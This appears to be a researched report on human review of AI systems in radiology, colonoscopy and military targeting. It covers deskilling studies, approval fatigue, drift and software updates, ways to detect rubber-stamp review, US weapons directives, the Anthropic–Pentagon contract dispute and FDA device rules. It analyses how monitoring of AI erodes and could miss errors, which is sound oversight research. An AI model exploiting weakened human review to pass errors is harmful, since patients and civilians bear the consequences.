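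Even if the United States published how many proposed targets in Iran its reviewers rejected, that would only give a rejection rate, like the one for blood clots. To calculate a catch rate, investigators would need to establish what was at each location, including those that reviewers rejected. Armed forces assess the damage after many attacks, but they have little reason to check a target they decided not to strike.

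## How review becomes a formality after training and approval

Most experiments follow reviewers for a few hours or weeks, but doctors and officers may work with the same system for years. In that time their review can become nominal without anyone changing the rules. The usual account of how this happens has six steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system performs well in tests | Trials show this for many medical systems, but armed forces publish little |
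| Reviewers rarely see it fail | This follows from a low error rate |
| Reviewers check less | Experiments show it, and hospital records are consistent with it |
| Managers raise the workload or cut staff | Some examples exist, but few link the change to missed errors |
| Reviewers' skills fade | One study suggests it, and later ones found no such effect |
| Reviewers can no longer work without the system | This is an argument, without direct measurements |

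### An argument from 1983

The argument is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about automated factories and power plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

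Both jobs become harder because the machine does everything else. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced. But the operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do that.

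If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operators who monitor it may have no good way to tell when a decision is wrong. Bainbridge called their job "an impossible task". This problem applies more to Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles than to radiology, where doctors can look at the scan themselves and often find disease that the software missed.

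The people who monitored the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge also warned that later generations would not have the same skills. Most experienced radiologists who check AI today learned to read scans without it. Good results from today's teams therefore don't show how well people who have trained with AI from the start will catch its errors.

*Ironies of Automation* mainly presents an argument and reports few measurements of its own. It concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at stepping in. The Army's planned eight-hour course for Maven operators seems to conflict with that advice.

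### From fewer visible errors to fewer checks

Suppose a radiologist reviews 40 AI drafts a day and one draft in 2,000 contains a serious error. Such an error will appear about once every 50 working days, and the radiologist will learn from it only if they notice it.

Less careful review can make a system seem more reliable, which can then justify checking even less. If a system errs in one case in 500 and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the reviewer finds one error in every 625 cases. If the catch rate falls to 40%, the reviewer finds one in every 1,250. The system now seems twice as reliable, although its error rate has not changed.

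The experiments on automation bias support this step, but records from real use are harder to interpret. For example, the falling rejection rate for blood-clot flags could reflect either well-founded trust or weaker checking.

AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves, can wear reviewers down in another way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Part of the evidence is users' own accounts, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

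Managers can then turn the time saved into extra work. At Northwestern, the time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, which over eight hours of uninterrupted reading would raise a radiologist's output from about 152 reports to 180. If the hospital makes 180 the daily target, a radiologist who wants ten extra minutes for a puzzling scan has to take them from nearly four other patients. Because the target is based on the average case, it leaves no extra time for unusual scans, where a careful check matters most.

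Northwestern did not report setting such a target. The clearest examples of this pressure are military. The Army, for example, hoped that a small Maven team could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. There is little evidence on how many more errors get through after managers make such changes.

### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can draw a box around a suspected growth on the live video.

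Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on certain dates. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

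Without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A hospital that compared only its days with and without AI would conclude that the software had raised detection by about three percentage points. But detection with AI was about three points lower than before the software arrived, though chance could explain the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because their doctors had become worse at working without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that one would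 have to check whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

The main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, so they couldn't test whether doctors were rushing.

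The drop was also uneven. The detection rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates tended to fall furthest at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues say this might be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results are followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it explains the overall drop only if the group as a whole had unusually good results in the first three months.

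The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. Doctors found six cancers before the software arrived and eight on AI-off days afterwards. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that the doctors had begun to miss the most serious disease.

### What later studies found

A Norwegian trial tested the same question with a different design. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result:

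| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software. The less experienced doctors didn't keep a clear benefit, since their apparent gain almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results count against a loss as large as the Polish one but are still compatible with a fall of about five points. The software also hadn't improved their results, and people who gain little from a tool may not come to depend on it.

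Two more studies are reassuring, but neither is strong. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), describes research by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in how well they performed examinations without AI. The research team included developers of the software, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

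The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone. In an eye-tracking experiment that both teams cite, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on. If that habit carried over to days without AI, the Polish doctors could have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

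Even a temporary effect would matter for oversight, because software crashes or starts to miss disease during routine use, when doctors still have the habits they formed around it. The Polish study is closer to that situation than the Norwegian one.

Some doctors object to the word "deskilling". In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one task less because a tool does it reliably and give more attention to others. They compare this to using calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool fails or misleads them. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish study found no gain elsewhere to offset the lower detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating", which seems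 right.

### When the reviewer depends on the system

None of these studies shows that experienced doctors become unable to work without AI. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that this could happen gradually to pathologists who identify cells in bone marrow. If software takes over the routine slides, the pathologists see fewer ordinary cells and may lose the skill they need to recognise its mistakes. Hospitals want the software because they are short of specialists, and that shortage would also make it harder to give pathologists other practice. Gitau presents no measurements of this effect.

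Evidence on military skills is also scarce. A defence bill approved by a US Senate committee in June 2026 would direct the Pentagon to study how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

Mitchell and colleagues add that weak review could affect the next version of the AI, because developers often train models on human feedback. Suppose a radiologist signs a draft without noticing that it omits a fracture. If the developer then uses the signed report as a correct example, the new model trains on the old one's mistake. A test that relied on similar reports would count the omission as correct. This is a risk rather than a documented chain of events, but if it happened, the human check would appear to work while passing the AI's errors on to the next version.

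### The system and its surroundings change

Reviewers trust a system because of its past performance, which may no longer apply after drift, when the system's inputs change. In hospitals, new scanners or patient groups can cause drift, but in war the other side can cause it deliberately. If an army learns that the enemy's software recognises missile launchers by their outline, it can cover its own, build decoys or move them in civilian lorries. Tests against the old tactics then reveal little about the errors the software will make against the new ones.

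Drift is most dangerous after people have begun to check less. Suppose a system starts with an error rate of 1% and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors, leaving uncorrected errors in 0.2% of cases. Years later, the system's error rate has risen to 4% and the catch rate has fallen to 40%. Uncorrected errors now remain in 2.4% of cases, twelve times as many as before, although the system's own error rate has only quadrupled. Monitoring such as Vara's ATMON may detect some kinds of drift, but a reviewer who looks at one case at a time will struggle to notice a gradual change.

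Software updates change the system more abruptly. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future updates. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that the company can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one, but other changes may still need one.

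Regulatory review still happens under the plan, but earlier. This lets a company correct a known weakness without leaving patients on the old version while it waits for another decision. The drawback is that the FDA approves a method for making and testing an update before anyone has seen the results.

Even an update that makes a system more accurate can leave people worse at catching its errors. In an invented example, the old version makes 20 errors in 1,000 scans, and radiologists catch 16 because they know its weak spots. The updated version makes only 10, but they are unfamiliar, and radiologists catch three. The number of errors that reach patients rises from four to seven. The update would look like a success if the company tested only the software, so the company also needs to know how well radiologists catch the new version's errors.

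### Retesting weapons with a smaller test office

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for further testing after a system changes, including regression testing of software to check that an update hasn't damaged functions that used to work. The Senate committee's bill would go further. Liang reports that it would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries".

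That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, independently oversees tests of whether weapons work in combat-like conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by more than half. He said that some of its work was redundant and that it slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, from $336.1 million to $112.4 million, according to *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) from the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name. Congress can still reject the cut.

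The armed services still test their own weapons, but a smaller office weakens the check on those tests. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that the 2025 reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, reports that the office also dropped 99 programmes from its oversight list.

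This resembles the decline among individual reviewers. The office still exists and still has legal duties, but its staff have less time for each weapon and know less about it. The audit covers weapons in general, so it doesn't show that any particular AI system went into service with a fault that a larger office would have found.

### How to recognise nominal review

A signature is weak evidence that someone has checked a case. Bainbridge noted that operators were traditionally made to log instrument readings to keep them alert, but that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a radiologist can sign a draft or an officer can tick a box without checking the case.

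Time per case is more useful, mainly for detecting reviews too short to be real. If the evidence on a target takes a minute to open and read, an officer who approves the target after ten seconds hasn't examined the evidence. A longer time proves less, because the officer may have left the file open while on the phone. It also helps to check whether reviewers slow down for difficult cases, as PRAIM's radiologists did. Someone who spends the same few seconds on every case probably isn't adjusting the review to the case.

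The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, is easy to collect but says little by itself. Three invented hospitals each review 10,000 outputs and override 100 of them, or 1%:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 110 | 500 | 50 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 99 | 95 | 10 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reverse | 1 | 5 | 90 |
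| Total overrides | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors after review | 12 | 410 | 130 |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell Hospitals A, B and C apart. Hospital A has a good machine and careful reviewers, Hospital B's reviewers miss four-fifths of the errors, and Hospital C would do better without review.

To distinguish them, a hospital has to audit cases that reviewers approved as well as those they changed. Suppose reviewers correct five errors in 2,000 scans. Independent experts then read the other 1,995 without seeing the machine's answer or the reviewer's, and find 20 more errors. The reviewers caught five of 25 errors, or 20%. If the experts had found only one missed error, the reviewers would have caught five of six, or 83%, with the same number of overrides.

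The experts can make mistakes too, and for military targets they would need new evidence about the location as well as the original record.

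## Military rules on human control

An armed force's rules are the first thing that determines whether anyone has to review a target or a shot. The United States has published unusually detailed rules. They require human judgment about the use of force, but they don't require a person to approve each target, and a commander can exercise that judgment well before a weapon finds its target.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

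The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. According to Human Rights Watch, the first version made the United States the first country to publish such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

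The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who concludes that the only vehicles in an area are enemy tanks, and sends a munition to find and hit them, has exercised judgment in this sense, even if nobody sees the tank it hits.

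The requirements for testing and design are more specific. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Clearer controls might have prevented the second Patriot accident of 2003, in which an order to ready the launchers also let them fire.

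Unless exempt, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Among other things, they check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Horowitz calls the review a simple checklist based on existing rules. A modified weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

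| System | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile fired at a target that an operator selected | No |
| Supervised autonomous defence of a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks | No, if it targets equipment rather than people |
| Supervised autonomous defence of deployed drones or crewless vessels | No, if it targets equipment rather than people |
| Autonomous non-lethal weapon that uses no physical force, such as a radio-wave device that stalls engines | No, if it targets equipment rather than people |
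| Loitering munition that hunts a class of target | Yes |
| Autonomous weapon designed to kill people | Yes |
| Software that recommends targets but is not part of a weapon | No, because the directive doesn't cover it |

The exemption for defensive weapons is understandable, since they have to react within seconds and mostly fire at missiles. But crewed aircraft also count as equipment, so a system like Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt, even though that mode led to the death of a US Navy pilot.

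The gap in the directive's coverage of software may matter more. Maven helps people choose targets but doesn't fire weapons, so it probably isn't subject to the directive's reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The requirements for testing and human judgment still apply, but the officials outside the programme who would have checked that they were met no longer do so.

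Outsiders can't tell how often the review takes place. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required it. In 2023 an official declined to say whether that had changed.

### "Always in the loop"

Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 a defence official said that, under Directive 3000.09, the department "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. But the directive contains no such requirement, and Horowitz says its drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". Such a requirement would also conflict with the Phalanx gun's automatic mode.

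Horowitz thinks the confusion comes from mixing up the decision to authorise a mission with the decision to approve each target during it. A person always makes the first decision, but not necessarily the second. In one of Horowitz's examples, a commander sends a future uncrewed aircraft to attack enemy bombers, and the aircraft then finds them and fires. The commander is accountable for the decision to send the aircraft, but no person reviews its choice of a particular bomber.

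The official's statement could therefore be true of the mission without being true of the individual target. Nuclear weapons are the one clear exception. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

The April 2026 targeting doctrine goes further, envisioning AI that acts under human monitoring. It says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. It also warns against relying too much on AI and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply any. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use.

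Doctrine guides how staff plan and carry out attacks, but it doesn't exempt a weapon from Directive 3000.09.

### A new directive, due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI.

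The memorandum still requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. An operator who approves each target would meet that definition, but so might a team that looks at the results of a hundred strikes and then adjusts the software. A new directive based on this definition could therefore allow much less review of individual targets and still be described as keeping weapons under control.

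A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly-fire accidents and civilian deaths. He added that enemies might trick hastily fielded weapons into such accidents to get host countries to restrict or end American use of their bases and airspace. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

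Horowitz told NOTUS that possible changes were less of a concern because the military would put reliability first. But soldiers have a more direct reason to reject a weapon that might hit them than one that mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one far behind enemy lines, so their self-interest protects civilians less well.

By early December, three months after the deadline, the 2023 directive was still the latest public version, and no public report indicated that the Pentagon had issued a new one. It may have done so privately, since it also kept the April doctrine off its public websites. The defence secretary must by law notify Congress's defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service, so some members could know more than the public.

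The Pentagon is organising for much wider use of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's planners want new legal powers from Congress but expect Hegseth to delegate existing ones if Congress doesn't act, according to an internal memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

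### The dispute with Anthropic

Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. That phrase includes autonomous weapons because American law doesn't prohibit them.

The military already used Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its contract, which barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The company's limit on weapons was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows fully autonomous weapons after review.

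The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic challenged this in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company requested a rehearing, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) by The Next Web. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

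The government holds that suppliers shouldn't be able to restrict lawful military operations. The June memorandum made part of this general policy. Agencies must now ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can make exceptions for up to a year.

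A commander would have good reason to fear a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle. A limit agreed beforehand is less dangerous because the military can plan around it. But it still gives a private company influence over defence policy, and voters can't remove the company's executives. Anthropic's best counter-argument is that neither Congress nor the Pentagon had prohibited a use that the company, which knows its model well, considered unsafe.

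The contract's practical effect was also narrow. Anthropic's limits didn't prevent the military from using Claude to rank targets in Iran, because people still gave the formal approval. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't ensure that human reviewers have enough time or information. Anthropic's limits also cover only its own models, and the June memorandum directs agencies to obtain advanced models from several suppliers.

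### What Congress might add

Both chambers of Congress are considering rules on autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review process and its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to Liang, the bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how each system selected its targets and collect reports of failures and near misses.

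Those records could supply some of the missing evidence on how many of the machine's errors military reviewers catch, especially if they included rejected targets.

Taken literally, the requirement for a way to intervene might rule out a loitering munition that nobody can recall, even though such weapons are useful precisely when jamming cuts the radio link. Lawmakers may instead accept a weapon that stops by itself when it leaves a set area or reaches a time limit. NOTUS points out that the Senate text also leaves "appropriate" human judgment undefined.

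A much clearer rule, proposed in one bill, would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban that use.

The House committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It would instruct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its directive, but leave more of the decisions to the Pentagon. This would make the rules easier both to adapt as the technology changes and to weaken.

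Neither version is law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that on 17 November the two chambers still had to agree on and pass a combined bill, and that its prospects were uncertain. If no combined bill passes, the provisions could return in the next Congress. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027 and that Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. The Senate's provisions largely follow a bill that Reed introduced with Senator Chris Coons.

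### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target.

None of these rules explicitly requires a person to approve each shot, but autonomy can make the rules harder to follow. A commander might check a road at noon, find only military traffic and send a munition to search for lorries there. If it strikes at three, after buses carrying evacuees have joined the traffic, the commander's judgment about civilian harm is out of date. Limits on how long and how far a weapon can search reduce this problem, which is a good reason for the directive to require them.

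Supporters of a new treaty want more than this. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic propose three rules:

- a ban on weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without "meaningful human control"
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people
- regulations to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control

They prefer "control" to the Pentagon's "judgment" because it covers both the decision and the physical ability to act on it. A commander may judge an attack lawful but be unable to stop it three hours later. The Pentagon deleted several references to "control" from the directive in 2023, and an official told campaigners that this was partly for technical accuracy.

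The United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz objects to it, and to terms like "human in the loop", because they imply supervision that even existing guided missiles lack. That objection is fair against a rule requiring a human veto until impact. It is weaker against the campaigners' actual proposal, which concerns weapons that select their own targets, not missiles fired at a target chosen by a pilot. The phrase is still vague, because it leaves unclear whether limits on time, area and type of target count as control, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" is at least as vague.

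The two sides also disagree about the likely effect on civilians. In another 2018 paper, the US government argued that automated target selection could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to bystanders. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) warns of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and weaker accountability.

Both could be right about different weapons. Software may well recognise warships at sea better than a hurried crew does, but telling a fighter from a civilian is much harder. The Pentagon's exemptions already treat weapons aimed at equipment more leniently than those aimed at people, so a treaty that made the same distinction would have some precedent in American policy.

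American officials have said that the United States may have to develop these weapons if its rivals do. A treaty could reduce that pressure only if the rivals joined it and others could check their compliance. Checking is difficult because two weapons may differ only in their software.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful or indiscriminate weapons. In 2026 the convention's group of government experts completed a report setting out "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted states to use these elements to negotiate a binding agreement within a year.

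At the review conference, which ended early on 21 November, states agreed that the expert group should spend two years developing an instrument and then recommend whether to make it legally binding, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and noted that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations the month before.

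Both assessments are reasonable, because the conference moved from more than a decade of discussion to work on a text but postponed the main disagreement. The convention works by consensus, so a single state could still block a binding agreement. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 landmine ban did, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

The United States has generally preferred voluntary commitments. Its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support, but 58 states had endorsed its political declaration on responsible military AI by November 2024.

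The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that a British defence publication from 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", while a wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain thus uses the campaigners' phrase but, like the Pentagon, lets the degree of human involvement depend on the situation.

China has backed a ban on autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. Its 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks listed features such as no human control at any stage, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, attacks regardless of the target, and learning that exceeds human expectations. A loitering munition that an operator could recall would not fit this description. China could therefore support such a ban without giving up most of the autonomous weapons that armies are likely to want.

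### How firmly each safeguard binds

The safeguards differ in who can remove them:

| Type of safeguard | Examples | Who can remove or loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | The law of war, and US laws on reporting to Congress | States acting together for the law of war, and Congress for the reporting laws |
| Internal policy | Directive 3000.09, the April doctrine and British defence policy | The government or defence ministry that issued it |
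| Voluntary terms | Anthropic's contract limits and the 2023 political declaration | The supplier or state that made the commitment, or a customer that changes supplier |

The reporting laws require the Pentagon to disclose some decisions but don't require it to keep a person in the loop. It must tell Congress within 30 days about any waiver of Directive 3000.09, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, allows some details to go in a classified annex. A separate law requires yearly reports to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Lawmakers can use these reports to challenge a decision, but usually only after the Pentagon has made it.

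Even without a waiver, projects may not follow internal policy. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. It asked officials whether they followed the Pentagon's six 2021 principles for responsible AI. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

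Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the principles appear in a memo rather than a formal instruction, and the office that helps teach staff about them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The auditors wrote that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

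## Medical rules on human review

The Pentagon's directive doesn't specify how much human judgment is appropriate. Medical rules are usually more specific, but they set the amount product by product. Whether a clinician must look at a scan depends mainly on the software's intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the product does, for which patients, and who should operate it. A regulator or certifier checks the evidence for that use, and the maker may market the product only for that use. Software that moves urgent scans up a list is therefore meant to be used with a radiologist who reads every scan, while IDx-DR, the test for diabetic eye disease, can give its result without a clinician reading the images.

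### How FDA approval fixes the reader's role

The FDA sorts imaging software into types, and the legal definition of each type describes what the clinician still does:

| Type of software | What it may do | What a clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alert clinicians to urgent scans | Reads every scan, because the software may not remove any from the queue |
| Detection (CADe) | Mark suspicious areas | Reviews the whole image and makes the diagnosis |
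| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Mark areas and assess them | Reviews the whole image and makes the final judgment |
| Autonomous retinal screening | Report whether disease is present | Sees patients with a positive result |

Most assistive products reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It cleared one Harrison.ai product as triage software 95 days after receiving the application (FDA, 2026). IDx-DR had no equivalent, so it needed De Novo, a longer route for new types of device. Later makers of retinal software could then use 510(k) by comparing their products with IDx-DR, so the first autonomous approval for one kind of image makes the next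 one easier.

These rules bind device makers more than doctors. American law generally leaves doctors free to use a legally marketed device in ways the FDA hasn't reviewed. A hospital that stopped reading the scans its triage software hadn't flagged would mostly risk lawsuits, lost payments and trouble with the state medical board rather than action by the FDA.

In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let makers skip this review for several types of assistive software under certain conditions. It argued that radiologists readily notice the software's faults when they look at the images. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, it replied that a wrong output may lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone knows whether the patient has the disease. In breast screening, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA also found that, over several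 years, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of detection software, partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of those makers already had a product on the market.

The FDA thus declined to treat the radiologist as a substitute for testing the software. RSNA, the radiology society, had objected that the exemption would let new kinds of product into clinics without review. The American College of Radiology (ACR) also wants oversight of each hospital's use of AI before, during and after deployment, backed by a future accreditation scheme. That would fill a gap, because the FDA reviews a product's performance but doesn't control how many scans a hospital expects each radiologist to read in an hour.

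### Software that a doctor can check independently

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, takes some decision-support software out of the FDA's device rules altogether. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
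- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that analyses medical images fails the first condition, no matter how well it explains its results. Even an ordinary photograph counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a report summary can therefore escape device rules in practice, but it is still a device if it also finds the abnormalities in the scan. Drafting software like Northwestern's counts as a device.

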